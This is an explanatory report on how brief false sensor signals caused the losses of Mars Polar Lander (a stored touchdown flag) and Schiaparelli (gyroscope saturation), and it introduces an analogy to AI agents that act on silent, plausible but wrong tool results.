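# False sensor signals in the losses of Mars Polar Lander and Schiaparelli, and their lessons for AI agents

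## How a lander measures its descent

Mars Polar Lander and Schiaparelli were uncrewed spacecraft that NASA and the European Space Agency (ESA) lost during landings on Mars, in 1999 and 2016. Mars Polar Lander, bound for the south polar region, fell silent on arrival. The probable cause, according to *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) by the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which managed the mission, is that the software stored a brief signal from the unfolding legs as a touchdown and so shut the engines down too early. Schiaparelli, built to test a landing ahead of a later ExoMars mission, crashed after an overloaded gyroscope led its computer to calculate that it was below ground level, according to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*.

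In both accounts, a working sensor briefly gave a false or incomplete reading, and the software kept using that reading, or a sum that included it, afterward. To understand either fault, a reader needs to know how a lander works out where it is and why it must do so without help.

Engineers have to program a lander's response to a doubtful reading before it enters the atmosphere, because help from Earth would come too late. Al Chen of NASA says that the descent from the top of the Martian atmosphere to the ground takes six or seven minutes, and that for many of the agency's landings a radio signal took 10 to 15 minutes to reach Earth. A command sent in reply takes just as long. For the Perseverance rover in 2021, JPL's *Perseverance Rover's Entry, Descent and Landing Profile* gives about seven minutes for the descent and more than 11 minutes for the signal, so the rover was already on the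 ground when the team heard that it had entered the atmosphere. Mars Polar Lander's descent would have lasted about five and a half minutes.

### The steps of a powered landing

A powered landing uses rocket engines for the final descent, where some other missions have used airbags. Powered landers all follow nearly the same sequence of events, and Schiaparelli's is well documented. Tolker-Nielsen (2017) records what triggered each step in *EXOMARS 2016*, the report of the inquiry he chaired as ESA's Inspector General. Aboudan, Colombatti and colleagues (2018), in *ExoMars 2016 Schiaparelli Module Trajectory and Atmospheric Profiles Reconstruction*, calculated the speeds and heights from data the lander transmitted during the descent. The table shows the planned sequence.

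| Step | What happens | Trigger on Schiaparelli |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | The capsule meets the atmosphere at about 6 km/s, behind a heat shield | Accelerometers register the first drag |
| Parachute | A mortar fires the parachute out at about twice the speed of sound | Measured deceleration reaches a set level |
| Heat shield release | The front shield falls away | A timer, 40 seconds after the parachute |
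| Radar on | The radar starts to measure distance and speed relative to the ground | 15 seconds after confirmation that the shield has gone |
| Separation | The lander drops out of the back shell, which stays with the parachute | Estimated altitude falls below a limit that the computer works out on board |
| Engines | Nine small engines brake the fall for about 30 seconds | Separation has taken place |
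| Touchdown | The engines stop about 2 metres up, and a crushable structure absorbs the drop | A combined figure for estimated height and vertical speed falls below a preset value |

Mars Polar Lander had much the same sequence. Its legs unfolded while it still hung from the parachute, and its twelve engines were meant to run until sensors in the legs detected the ground. Both landers needed engines because the Martian atmosphere is too thin for a parachute alone to slow them enough to land safely. Aboudan and colleagues estimated from two radar measurements taken ten seconds apart that Schiaparelli was descending at about 79 metres a second (more than 280 kilometres an hour) under its parachute.

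Software moves the lander from one step to the next when it detects the trigger in the table's right-hand column, usually a value crossing a threshold. A few of these values come almost directly from a sensor, such as the deceleration at which the software releases the parachute. One trigger is a timer. The later steps depend on altitude, which the lander has no instrument to measure directly. The software computes it from several readings, and the result is part of the *state estimate*, engineers' term for the computed position, speed and attitude.

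JPL describes these triggers as gates that the software opens for each event, and found that most phases of Mars Polar Lander's descent had only one criterion for moving on. The review board accepted that a simple design can be justified in so short a sequence. But with only one criterion, the move to the next phase depends on a single value. The sequence stops if that value never crosses its threshold, and the next step comes too soon if it crosses in error. Some steps, such as releasing the parachute, can't be undone.

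### From rotation rates to altitude

A spacecraft's *attitude* is its orientation, meaning which way it points and how far it tilts. A lander gets its attitude from an *inertial measurement unit* (IMU), a box of gyroscopes and accelerometers. The gyroscopes measure how fast the craft is turning about each of three axes, and the accelerometers measure the acceleration caused by forces such as drag. Schiaparelli carried one IMU.

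A gyroscope of this kind gives a rate of turn and says nothing about the direction in which the craft is pointing. The software gets from one to the other by adding up. It takes the last known angle, multiplies the current rate by the short time since the last reading, and adds the product:

new angle = old angle + rate × time step

Mathematicians call this integration. Schiaparelli's navigation software produced its results 100 times a second. The craft arrived at Mars spinning at about 16 degrees a second, so each step of a hundredth of a second added 0.16 degrees to the angle about that axis, and a full turn took 22.5 seconds. (Real flight software tracks rotation about all three axes together, with a set of four numbers known as a quaternion, but the adding-up works in the same way.)

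Calculating attitude from gyroscope rates requires a known starting attitude. On Schiaparelli, a Sun sensor provided this after the craft woke from hibernation, about an hour before entry. From then on, as Tolker-Nielsen describes the design, the craft calculated its attitude by integrating the gyroscope rates.

With this method, a brief gyroscope error can leave a lasting error in the estimated attitude. Suppose a gyroscope reads 20 degrees per second too high for half a second. The sum is then 10 degrees too large, and it stays 10 degrees off even if the gyroscope works perfectly for the rest of the flight, because every correct increment is added to a wrong total. Only a fresh measurement from outside the sum, such as another sighting of the Sun, can remove the error.

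Errors also build up in the accelerometer data, because the software adds up accelerations to get speed, then adds up speeds to get position. A small early error in acceleration therefore grows into a large one in height. The software also needs the attitude to know in which direction each acceleration points, since the accelerometers turn with the craft. In Aboudan and colleagues' reconstruction, the standard deviation for altitude (roughly, the typical size of the error) was 2 kilometres at entry and nearly 8 kilometres at heat shield release. Some of that growth is specific to this flight, because they had widened the error margin on one gyroscope a thousandfold for the opening of the parachute, when its readings had gone out of range. The standard deviation fell to 39 metres once radar measurements entered the calculation.

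That is why a lander carries radar. A radar altimeter sends out a beam and times the echo, which gives the *slant range*: the distance to the ground along the beam. Slant range equals altitude only if the beam points straight down. If the lander tilts, the beam meets the ground off to one side and travels further than the true height. Over flat ground the correction is a line of school trigonometry:

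altitude = slant range × cos(angle from the vertical)

At one point in Schiaparelli's descent, for example, the radar measured 4,764 metres along its central beam while the lander hung 4.9 degrees off the vertical. The cosine of 4.9 degrees is 0.996, so the formula gives an altitude of about 4,747 metres, 17 metres less than the range. Aboudan and colleagues calculated 4,756 metres by fitting a flat surface to the readings from all four radar beams. Ten seconds earlier, the lander had been tilted about 20 degrees, probably by a side wind, and the range exceeded the altitude by nearly 400 metres.

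The reconstruction calculated the lander's tilt from the radar beams. The onboard software instead took the tilt from its attitude estimate, a running sum of gyroscope rates that began before entry. It multiplied each new radar range by the cosine of that tilt to get the altitude that triggered the last steps of the landing. An error in the tilt could therefore make the altitude wrong even if the range was correct.

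A small error in the estimated tilt barely changes the computed altitude. If a lander hangs upright 5,000 metres up and its software puts the tilt at 5 degrees, the computed altitude is only 19 metres too low. At an estimated tilt of 60 degrees, the computed altitude is half the true value, and at 90 degrees it is zero. Beyond 90 degrees the cosine is negative, so the software computes a negative altitude, which makes no physical sense.

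### Terms for faults and checks

Two kinds of bad reading come up repeatedly. A *transient* is a brief false signal that ends by itself, like the chirp of a doorbell when a passing lorry shakes the wall. *Saturation* occurs when the true input exceeds a sensor's range, so the sensor gives only its limit. For example, a bathroom scale that stops at 150 kilograms shows 150 for anyone heavier. Schiaparelli's gyroscopes had a design limit of about 187.5 degrees a second, according to Aboudan and colleagues. A saturated reading looks like an ordinary measurement, so it can be mistaken for the true value when it is only a lower bound.

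Either kind of reading may last only milliseconds, and it does lasting harm only if the software keeps some trace of it. The trace can be the running sum described above or a *stored flag*, a true-or-false value that remains after the signal that set it has gone, much as a "do not disturb" sign stays on a hotel door after the guest has left. Stored flags are useful and common in complex programs, but they cause errors when a later step treats a record of an earlier event as a description of the present.

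Engineers use checks to guard against bad values, and two types should be distinguished. The first, a *sanity check*, tests whether a value is physically possible, such as whether an altitude is above zero. A nurse who sees 60 °C on a clinical thermometer knows the reading is wrong without using a second thermometer. The check is simple because it needs only one value and some knowledge of the world, but it misses wrong values that are plausible, such as those from a thermometer stuck at 37 °C.

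A *consistency check* tests whether two sources of information about the same quantity agree, as when a traveller compares a wristwatch with the station clock. It can catch errors that look plausible, but it can't show by itself which source is wrong. If the watch and clock differ by ten minutes, at least one of them is wrong, and the traveller needs some further reason to trust either. In software, an engineer has to write the rule for choosing between sources, and one who expects only the clock to fail will write a rule that always selects the watch.

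The lander is still falling after a check rejects a value, so the software needs another way to control the descent. A *fallback mode* is a prepared way to continue with less information, as a driver follows road signs when the satellite navigation fails. Without one, the software can detect a bad value but have no way to respond to it. In his report, Tolker-Nielsen recommends sanity checks for future landers and adds that they would require back-up modes for landing in a degraded state.

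### The comparison with AI agents

An AI agent is a language model, the type of program behind chatbots, set up to carry out a task over several steps by calling tools. A tool is any outside program that the model can call; *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) lists file systems, databases, shells (command lines) and APIs, the interfaces through which one program requests data from another. The *harness* is the ordinary program around the model that runs its tool calls and passes back the results. A *silent tool error* is a tool result that is well formed and plausible but wrong, with no error message. (*Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) also includes results that are only incomplete or ambiguous, if nothing discloses this.) In *SilentProbe*, Ye and Dang (2026) queried a commercial service for vice-presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees. With a comma in the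 size range, as the supplier's format required, the service returned 28,417 results. With a hyphen, it returned 160,884, the same number as with no size range, and it marked both responses as successful. This report compares agents with landers because a model acts on such results without observing the database directly, just as landing software acts on sensor readings without any other view of the ground.

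## Mars Polar Lander: a leg-deployment signal stored as a touchdown

The last task of Mars Polar Lander's software was to switch off the twelve engines as soon as a foot touched the ground. Thrust had to end within 50 milliseconds of contact, because firing longer with one foot down could tip the lander over. A chapter of the JPL review board's report, *Mars Polar Lander/Deep Space 2 Loss*, explains step by step how this part of the software could stop the engines while the lander was still 40 metres up.

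### The leg sensors

Each of the three legs had a Hall effect sensor, an electronic switch that responds to magnetism, next to a small magnet. When the foot touched the ground, its mechanism shifted the magnet relative to the sensor. The magnetic field at the sensor then fell below a set level, and the sensor's output changed from false to true. Any other jolt that moved the mechanism far enough produced the same output.

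The landing sequence included such a jolt. The legs travelled folded and swung out about 1,500 metres above the ground. As they reached their landing position and rebounded, the sensors usually switched on for some milliseconds. JPL's electronics reviewers pointed out that the circuit had no electrical filter to remove such short pulses. Tests had revealed the pulses well before launch, but the written software requirements did not mention them.

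The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and accepted a touchdown only after two consecutive true readings from the same leg, so a single stray reading had no effect. After a real touchdown, the first true reading would arrive within 10 milliseconds and the second 10 milliseconds later, so confirming it would take between 10 and 20 of the 50 milliseconds available.

A touchdown signal from any one of the three legs was enough to shut down all the engines. On a slope, one foot would touch before the others, and the lander could tip over if the engines kept firing until a second foot came down. The other legs served as backups in case the sensor in the first leg failed. The design was sensible, but it also meant that a false signal from a single sensor could shut down the engines.

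Two more rules should have kept the software from acting on false signals. The first was that the software must not use the touchdown readings until the radar sensed an altitude of 40 metres (the engineers had originally chosen 12). By then the legs had been in position for about a minute and the sensors were giving no signal. The second was to test each sensor before use, so that the software could ignore one that had stuck in the "on" position.

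### How the flag outlived the signal

The touchdown monitor, the program that checked the leg sensors, started several minutes before the lander entered the atmosphere, about 12 minutes before it was due to reach an altitude of 40 metres. The engineers started it this early to keep the processor's workload constant throughout the descent, because sudden changes in load had caused trouble on other missions.

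The monitor used six variables. One recorded only whether the monitor was running, and two held the latest reading from a sensor and the reading before it. The remaining three decided what happened to the engines:

- *Indicator State* became TRUE when a leg gave two consecutive true readings. This is a stored flag in the sense defined earlier.
- *Indicator Health* was GOOD unless the test at 40 metres found the sensor stuck on, in which case it became FAILED.
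- *Event Enabled* was DISABLED until the radar sensed 40 metres, and ENABLED from then on.

The engines stopped if, for any one leg, Indicator State was TRUE, Indicator Health was GOOD and Event Enabled was ENABLED. The table shows how these variables changed for a leg whose sensor produced a long enough pulse. Times are measured from atmospheric entry.

| Moment | Latest two readings | Indicator State | Indicator Health | Event Enabled |
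|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor starts, before entry | FALSE, FALSE | FALSE | GOOD | DISABLED |
| Legs unfold at about 1,500 m (4 min 13 s) | TRUE, TRUE | TRUE | GOOD | DISABLED |
| Pulse ends, milliseconds later | FALSE, FALSE | TRUE | GOOD | DISABLED |
| Radar senses 40 m, and the health test runs (5 min 16 s) | FALSE, FALSE | TRUE | GOOD | ENABLED |
| Monitor's next pass | FALSE, FALSE | TRUE | GOOD | ENABLED, so the engines stop |

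The Indicator State column shows the fault. While the monitor was running, one instruction could set the flag to TRUE, but none could set it back to FALSE, so the flag stayed TRUE after the pulse ended and the readings returned to FALSE. The engines stopped 63 seconds after the flag was set. In that time the monitor read the same sensor about 6,300 times, at 100 readings a second. Those readings correctly showed no touchdown, but they had no effect on the flag.

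The health test missed the problem because it checked the sensor's readings and ignored the stored flag. It marked a sensor as FAILED if the latest two readings were both TRUE, which is a good way to detect a sensor that has stuck on. By 40 metres the sensor was working properly again, so it passed. The software then based its engine decision on both that current result and a flag the same sensor had set a minute earlier. A sensor that stuck on for the whole 63 seconds would have been safer, because the test would have caught it and the software would have relied on the other two legs. Engineers had tried the stuck-on case before the flight, and the software handled it correctly.

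The software also had good evidence that the lander was still in the air. It enabled the engine shutdown because the radar had just measured an altitude of 40 metres, and on the next pass it treated the lander as being on the ground without comparing the stored touchdown signal with that altitude.

NASA was preparing a sister craft for launch in 2001, with much the same touchdown software. Its engineers corrected the fault with one line. This is a single pass of the monitor for one leg, simplified from JPL's flow diagram:

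```
LastReading    = CurrentReading
CurrentReading = value from the leg sensor
IndicatorState = FALSE                  (added for the 2001 lander)

if LastReading and CurrentReading are both TRUE:
    IndicatorState = TRUE

if IndicatorState is TRUE
   and IndicatorHealth is GOOD
   and EventEnabled is ENABLED:
    stop the engines
```

With the added line, the software clears the flag on every pass before checking the readings, so the flag can be TRUE only if the latest two readings are both TRUE. A pulse from the unfolding legs still sets it, but this happens at 1,500 metres, when the software can't yet stop the engines, and the flag clears within 10 milliseconds of the last TRUE reading. A real touchdown still stops the engines, because the foot stays pressed against the ground and the readings stay TRUE. The line doesn't make the sensors less sensitive, so a jolt of the same length below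 40 metres would also stop the engines.

An engineer's mistake revealed the fault after the loss. While testing the 2001 lander, the engineer pressed the button that simulated touchdown, realized it was too early in the run and let go. The simulated descent continued, but the engines later shut down unexpectedly before the landing. Pressing and releasing the button had produced a brief false touchdown signal, as the legs did when they unfolded.

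### How long the false signals lasted

The test with the button proved that a brief signal could stop the engines, but it did not show whether the legs produced a long enough signal on 3 December 1999.

The flag needed two readings in a row, 10 milliseconds apart. A pulse shorter than 10 milliseconds can contain only one reading, so it never sets the flag. A pulse of 20 milliseconds or more always contains at least two. Between those lengths, the outcome depends on when the pulse starts. Suppose it lasts *d* milliseconds, and the first reading falls *u* milliseconds after the start, where *u* is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. The next reading comes at *u* + 10. It falls inside the pulse only if *u* is less than *d* − 10, so:

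chance of setting the flag = (*d* − 10) / 10, for *d* between 10 and 20 milliseconds

A 12-millisecond pulse therefore has a 20% chance of setting the flag, and an 18-millisecond pulse has an 80% chance. The formula holds if the pulse starts at a random time relative to the readings, which seems a fair assumption for a mechanical event.

Engineers unfolded the legs of a development model and of the lander itself in ground tests, which gave pulses with mean durations between 5 and 33 milliseconds. Six tests produced no pulse, but JPL had reason to suspect a faulty sensor or leg in those cases. The development model's legs had unfolded so often that their pulses might no longer match those of the real lander, whose legs had unfolded only twice before the flight.

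To get better evidence, engineers put the 2001 lander in a vacuum chamber at temperatures like those on Mars and unfolded all three legs twice. The table lists the measured pulses and the chance, calculated with the formula above, that each would set the flag.

| Position of the leg | Pulse in test 1 | Chance in test 1 | Pulse in test 2 | Chance in test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 degrees | 12 ms | 20% | 16 ms | 60% |
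| 120 degrees | 26.5 ms | 100% | 12 ms | 20% |
| 240 degrees | 7.3 ms | 0% | 25 ms | 100% |

In each of the two tests, one leg gave a pulse of more than 20 milliseconds, long enough to stop the engines early, and it was a different leg each time. The leg at 240 degrees gave the shortest pulse in one test and the longest in the other, which suggests that the problem wasn't a single badly made leg. JPL also says the 16-millisecond pulse would have stopped the engines, although by its own rule a pulse of that length does so only some of the time. This doesn't change the conclusion, because the 25-millisecond pulse in the same test was long enough to stop them.

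JPL called it "almost a certainty" that at least one of Mars Polar Lander's legs had set the flag. The six vacuum-chamber measurements alone support a slightly weaker claim. On average, they give each leg a 50% chance of setting the flag, so if the three legs behave independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%. This estimate is rough because six measurements are few and legs on the same craft may not be independent. The board also had results from the earlier tests, most of which had produced pulses long enough to stop the engines.

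### The fall from 40 metres

When the radar sensed 40 metres, the lander was descending at about 13 metres a second and still slowing down. Without thrust it would have sped up again under Martian gravity, which is about three-eighths of Earth's, or 3.7 metres per second squared. If the drag of the thin air is ignored, the usual formula for constant acceleration gives the speed at the ground:

impact speed² = 13² + 2 × 3.7 × 40 = 465

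The square root of 465 is 21.6, so the lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres a second, or nearly 80 kilometres an hour, a little over two seconds after the engines stopped. JPL's description of the failure gives 22 metres a second, which this calculation supports, but its walkthrough of the logic three pages later gives "approximately 20".

The planned touchdown speed was 2.4 metres a second. At nine times that speed, the legs and frame would have had to absorb about eighty times as much energy, and JPL concludes that the lander could not have survived. The original limit of 12 metres would have shortened the fall, but even a lander that had already slowed to 2.4 metres a second would have hit the ground at nearly 10 metres a second.

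### How sure the cause is

The tests show what the software does with a pulse of a given length, but there is no record of what it did on Mars because the lander sent no data during its descent. Its signal stopped as planned at 12:02 p.m. Pacific time, when the craft turned for entry and its antenna no longer pointed at Earth. The lander was due to touch down at 12:14 and send its first transmission from the surface 24 minutes later, but that transmission never arrived.

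Mars Polar Lander had no radio link during its descent because the project's budget rule allowed spending only on equipment that directly contributed to a safe landing. JPL considered this decision defensible for a single project but not for a series of missions, because losing a lander without descent data left later landers exposed to the same fault.

The board nevertheless saw "little doubt" about the probable cause. It had examined 33 ways in which the landing could have failed and sorted them by plausibility. It rated two as implausible and 24 as plausible but unsupported, meaning that the evidence counted against them without ruling them out. Seven were plausible, which in the board's usage means only that it couldn't exclude them. The rating is not an estimate of probability. Besides the early engine shutdown, the plausible failures were:

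- **Heat shield.** A micrometeoroid had damaged the shield on the way to Mars, and it burned through during entry.
- **Dynamic effects.** The lander lost control during powered descent, because the engineers' simplified models had overstated its margin for error.
- **Centre of mass.** Propellant had moved between the tanks and unbalanced the lander, which then lost control.
- **Surface conditions.** The ground was too steep or too soft for the lander, and perhaps also for two small probes that travelled with it.
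- **Landing site.** The lander came down on a local slope of more than 10 degrees, or on a rock more than 30 centimetres tall.
- **Parachute.** The back shell struck the lander after touchdown, or the parachute settled over it. Simulations put the chance that they came down close enough at about 1%.

John Casani, who chaired the board, repeated its conclusion to Congress three weeks after the report. He called the evidence for an early engine shutdown compelling but added that no flight data corroborated it (*Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, Casani, 2000).

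From the leg tests, JPL concluded that an early shutdown was likely, "assuming that the MPL was still healthy" when powered descent began. The tests are therefore no evidence against a burned-through heat shield or a loss of control, either of which could have destroyed the lander before it reached 40 metres. But if the legs had almost certainly set the flag, a gentle landing was very unlikely, and so were the explanations that require one, such as a steep landing site or a draped parachute.

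The touchdown fault cannot explain why the two small probes were also silent, because they had no engines or legs. If the fault destroyed the lander, something else must have silenced the probes. They belonged to a separate experiment called Deep Space 2 and travelled to Mars on the lander's cruise stage, which supplied power and propulsion on the way. They were meant to break away shortly before entry and hit the ground about 60 kilometres from the lander, but neither sent a signal.

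If the lander never separated from the cruise stage, that one failure could explain the loss of the lander and both probes, because the probes could not have separated either. JPL examined this possibility intensively and thought it unlikely, since the circuits that triggered the separation had all worked in tests before launch. It is also quite possible that the probes failed for separate reasons. They were an experiment with high-risk technology, and nobody had tested a complete, powered probe in a high-speed impact. The board found four plausible ways they could have failed but could not say which was most likely.

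A separate panel, the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team, also named false touchdown signals as the most probable cause. It referred to the board's report for the analysis, so its agreement adds expert endorsement but no independent evidence.

### Searches for the wreck

Finding the wreck could have settled part of the question. For example, a crushed lander near its parachute and back shell would show that the heat shield had held and that powered descent had begun.

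NASA's Mars Global Surveyor orbiter began photographing the landing area on 16 December 1999 and covered more than 300 square kilometres at 1.5 metres per pixel. According to JPL, the lander would have filled one or two pixels and the parachute three or four, in images of nearly 150 million pixels. Three organisations analysed the images but found no conclusive evidence of the lander or the parachute.

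Two claimed sightings followed. In 2001 the National Imagery and Mapping Agency, a US intelligence agency that specialises in satellite images, thought it had located the lander. NASA said the features could instead be noise from the orbiter's camera, SpaceDaily reported at the time. In May 2005 the team that operated the camera announced its own candidate, in an image from January 2000. The image showed a bright patch that resembled a parachute, and a pale dot in a dark area where the engines might have blown the dust away.

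The camera team got a sharper picture of the site that September, on its sixth attempt. JPL's *Mars Polar Lander NOT Found* (2005) reports that the "parachute" was the sunlit side of a small hill and the "lander" was a single pixel of camera noise. Both images contain many small spots, but in different places, as expected of noise rather than objects on the ground. The team withdrew its claim and left the search to HiRISE, a more powerful camera then on its way to Mars.

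The HiRISE camera seemed to have a good chance of finding the lander. Lakdawalla (2008), in *Hunting for Mars Polar Lander with HiRISE*, noted that the crash site was known more precisely than that of any other missing Mars lander, and the camera team released its images so that the public could help. HiRISE's *Search for the Mars Polar Lander* (2009) presents one image from a further series. By 2012 the searchers had found nothing, and Lakdawalla (2012), in *Discouraging the search for Mars Polar Lander*, advised volunteers against scanning images on their own. The ground near the south pole is so rough that many volunteers believed they had found the lander in the first image they opened. Six and a half Martian years had also passed since the crash. At the site of Phoenix, which landed intact in the far north in 2008, two Martian winters had hidden the parachute and the dark marks around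 the lander.

The failure to find a wreck is therefore weak evidence for or against any explanation. One HiRISE caption also misstates the probable cause, saying that the false signal led the lander to cut its parachute hundreds of feet up. In the board's account, the lander had already left its parachute by that height, and the flag stopped the engines at 40 metres (about 130 feet).

### Faults found before Phoenix flew

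Phoenix provided better evidence than the images because it was largely the lander built for a 2001 mission. NASA cancelled that mission after losing Mars Polar Lander, which Scientific American's *Digging Mars* calls the craft's twin, and the 2001 lander stayed in storage in Denver until NASA selected the Phoenix project in 2003. The new team inherited 42 corrective actions from two review boards. Goldstein, the project manager, was convinced that the design had other faults. In *Working with a Team of Zealots & Skeptics* (2013), he recalls telling the engineers at their first meeting that he would recommend against a launch if they dealt with only those 42. The team found more than a dozen other faults in the landing system, some of which bear on what may have happened in 1999.

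The most serious problem was that the radar could mistake the discarded heat shield, falling below the lander, for the ground. This came to light after a radar engineer noticed strange behaviour in a simulation, a few months before the spacecraft was due at the launch site. NASA's *Intense Testing Paved Phoenix Road to Mars* (2008) quotes the chief engineer, Dara Sabahi, who said that this error would make the computed altitude much too low and called the outcome "a guaranteed failure". The engineers solved the problem by adjusting the timing of the radar pulses.

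JPL's board had considered the same failure for Mars Polar Lander in 2000. If the radar had picked up the heat shield, the lander could have dropped from its parachute too early, run out of propellant and fallen. The board rated this as plausible but unsupported. The Phoenix simulations make it a stronger candidate because they show that the radar could make this mistake under some conditions, but they can't show whether those conditions occurred during the 1999 descent.

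Another fault affected the connectors that carried power and signals between the cruise stage and the lander's capsule. They had to pull apart at separation, and Goldstein writes that their safety margin was too small at the temperatures expected then. His team increased the clearance inside the connectors and added heaters. A failure to separate is the one event that would account for the loss of both the lander and the two probes. The reviewers in 2000 had inspected sample connectors from Mars Polar Lander and found that they took considerable force to pull apart even at room temperature, and more in the cold. However, an inadequate margin is far from proof that the connectors jammed, and the board had judged the separation tests for Mars Polar Lander adequate.

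The Phoenix team also found a danger that the board had not listed. Parts of the cruise stage could survive entry and catch up with the capsule. To keep the debris to one side, the team changed the order of events so that the capsule separated from the cruise stage before turning to its entry attitude.

Phoenix engineers added detail about two other dangers the board had already suspected. They calculated a 3 to 5% chance, depending on the wind, that the lander would touch its parachute again after leaving it, and added a manoeuvre to steer clear. The board's figure of about 1% for Mars Polar Lander isn't directly comparable, because it covered only a parachute or back shell that landed close enough to reach the lander on the ground. The second danger came from the engines, which braked the lander by firing in rapid pulses. According to *Phoenix Mars Lander*, an article on Space.com, vibration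 from the valves spread through the whole structure of the spacecraft, and Mars Polar Lander had used a similar system. This resembles the loss of control through dynamic effects that the board could not rule out.

Just before Phoenix launched in August 2007, a fault turned up in the connection between its descent camera and the lander's electronics. The fault had a very small chance of causing a serious gyroscope error during the landing. The Planetary Society's *No descent images or sounds from Phoenix* reports that the team decided not to use the camera, which was meant to photograph the ground during the descent. Mars Polar Lander also carried a descent camera, but it isn't clear whether its electronics had the same weakness.

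Phoenix landed safely on 25 May 2008. The known faults had been corrected before it flew, so its success is not evidence of which one destroyed Mars Polar Lander. But the Phoenix tests uncovered several more ways Mars Polar Lander could have been malfunctioning by the start of its powered descent, which weakens the board's assumption that it was still working properly then. The touchdown fault remains the best-supported explanation because it required only that the legs unfold as planned. In both vacuum-chamber tests, this produced a pulse long enough to stop the engines. The other explanations required something else to go wrong, such as a stray radar echo, a jammed connector or an unfavourable wind.

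## Schiaparelli: from a saturated gyroscope to a negative altitude

Schiaparelli transmitted data throughout its descent, so its last minutes are much better documented than Mars Polar Lander's. The Trace Gas Orbiter, which had carried it to Mars, received 8 kilobits a second. According to Aboudan and colleagues, the data included the lander's computed attitude ten times a second and its computed position once a second. This was only a small part of what the lander recorded, and the crash destroyed the rest, which was due to be sent after landing. But the transmitted data let investigators see the error in the lander's computed attitude.

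### From the parachute to the crash

The times in the table are in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) on 19 October 2016 and come from Tolker-Nielsen.

| Time (UTC) | Seconds after parachute deployment | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 14:45:23 | 0 | The mortar fires the parachute |
| 14:45:24 | about 1 | The lander swings too fast for one gyroscope to measure |
| 14:46:03 | 40 | A timer releases the heat shield |
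| 14:46:19 | 56 | The radar switches on |
| 14:46:46 | 83 | The software starts to use the radar despite a failed check |
| 14:46:49 | 86 | The lander drops out of the back shell and leaves the parachute |
| 14:46:51 | 88 | The engines start |
| 14:46:54 | 91 | The engines stop, about 3.7 km above the ground |
| 14:47:22 | 119 | The signal ends |
| 14:47:28 | 125 | The lander hits the ground at about 150 metres a second |
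| 14:48:05 | 162 | Expected time of landing |

Other sources differ by a few seconds. For example, Aboudan and colleagues put the separation from the back shell at 14:46:46. The signal also ended six seconds before the inquiry's time for the impact, and this gap is unexplained. Aboudan and colleagues say the last data packet came from shortly before the lander hit the ground, so the impact may have been slightly earlier than 14:47:28. None of these differences affects the explanation of the failure.

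The lander separated from its parachute far too early. ESA's *Schiaparelli with thrusters on* (2016) gives the planned height for separation as about 1.2 km. In Aboudan and colleagues' reconstruction, the lander was still 4.2 km above the ground at 14:46:45 and descending at roughly 75 metres a second, so it would have been at about 3.9 km when it separated four seconds later.

### One second of saturation

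Just before the parachute opened, the lander was flying steadily. Its axis pointed about 6.5 degrees away from its direction of travel, and it was turning sideways at less than 3 degrees a second. The parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound and filled in about a second. It slowed the lander at a peak rate of about 100 metres per second squared, roughly ten times Earth's gravity.

At that speed, a parachute's canopy repeatedly widens and narrows, so its pull on the lander varies. In Aboudan and colleagues' data, the force rose and fell about every 0.35 seconds, and the gyroscope saturated around the second peak. They suggest that the first pull had already tilted the lander, so the second swung it round faster. The inquiry board also considered gusts of wind, sideways canopy movement and uneven inflation, but concluded that the widening and narrowing could explain the fast rotation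 by itself.

The rotation exceeded the gyroscope's limit of about 187.5 degrees a second on one axis. (Tolker-Nielsen calls this movement pitch, and Aboudan and colleagues, who label the axes differently, call it yaw.) The IMU then set a saturation flag, a bit in its output that means the true rate is beyond the measurable range. While the flag was set, the navigation software used the limit as the rate of rotation and updated the attitude as usual.

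This rule is reasonable for a very short saturation. If the true rate rises just above the limit for a few hundredths of a second, the limit is a close estimate of it, and ignoring the rotation would cause a larger error. But the rule works only if the lander keeps turning in the same direction while the saturation flag is set.

Schiaparelli was swinging back and forth about 2.5 times a second, so its direction of rotation reversed every 0.2 seconds. However fast it turned at its peak, it could not have exceeded the gyroscope's limit in one direction for longer than that, and the time above the limit was probably much shorter. For example, if the swing was smooth and peaked at 200 degrees a second, each saturation lasted about 0.05 seconds. The true peak is unknown because the gyroscope could not measure it. The inquiry also left open whether there was one saturation or several in quick succession.

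The flag nevertheless stayed up for about one second. ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation makes progress* (2016), published five weeks after the crash, described this as longer than expected. The engineers had believed that the flag would last only 15 milliseconds. During that second the lander reversed direction several times, but the software continued to add rotation in one direction:

187.5 degrees a second × 1 second = 187.5 degrees

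The real movement was far smaller. A smooth swing that repeats 2.5 times a second and peaks at 187.5 degrees a second turns the lander only about 12 degrees to either side of its middle position. After one second, the lander would be pointing in nearly the same direction as before, while the software's estimate of its angle would have changed by about half a turn.

Tolker-Nielsen puts the final error at about 165 degrees, which is 22 degrees less than one second at 187.5 degrees a second would add. But the flag's duration is known only approximately, and at that rate it takes 0.88 seconds to add 165 degrees. The lander's real rotation during that second also affects the difference.

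The investigators found another mistake in the same part of the software. The specification did not fully state how to handle the sign of the rotation rate (clockwise or anticlockwise) during saturation, so the software could add the limit in the wrong direction. Tests after the crash showed that this made no difference to the outcome, because a turn of 165 degrees in either direction leaves an object almost upside down.

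### Why the investigators cleared the gyroscope

A faulty gyroscope could also have reported a very high rate of rotation, so the board tested that explanation. Engineers exposed the IMU to rotation above its limit and to combinations of rapid angular acceleration and sudden changes in linear acceleration that earlier tests had not covered. The IMU worked normally. Its readings after the saturation were also plausible, which counted against a hardware fault.

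Investigators also used the flight data to check the gyroscope readings against the accelerometers. The IMU was some distance from the lander's centre of gravity, so any rotation accelerated the IMU itself, and the accelerometers recorded this. When investigators calculated the rotation from the accelerometer data alone, the result agreed well with the gyroscope readings, so two kinds of sensor had measured the same movement.

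Broken hardware elsewhere on the lander could have caused a real but abnormal rotation. The prime contractor and a separate team of ESA specialists searched the records of known defects and of approved design deviations, and neither found anything that would explain it. NASA simulated the parachute opening with no broken parts, and in many cases the rotation exceeded the gyroscope's limit. The board concluded that such rates were to be expected.

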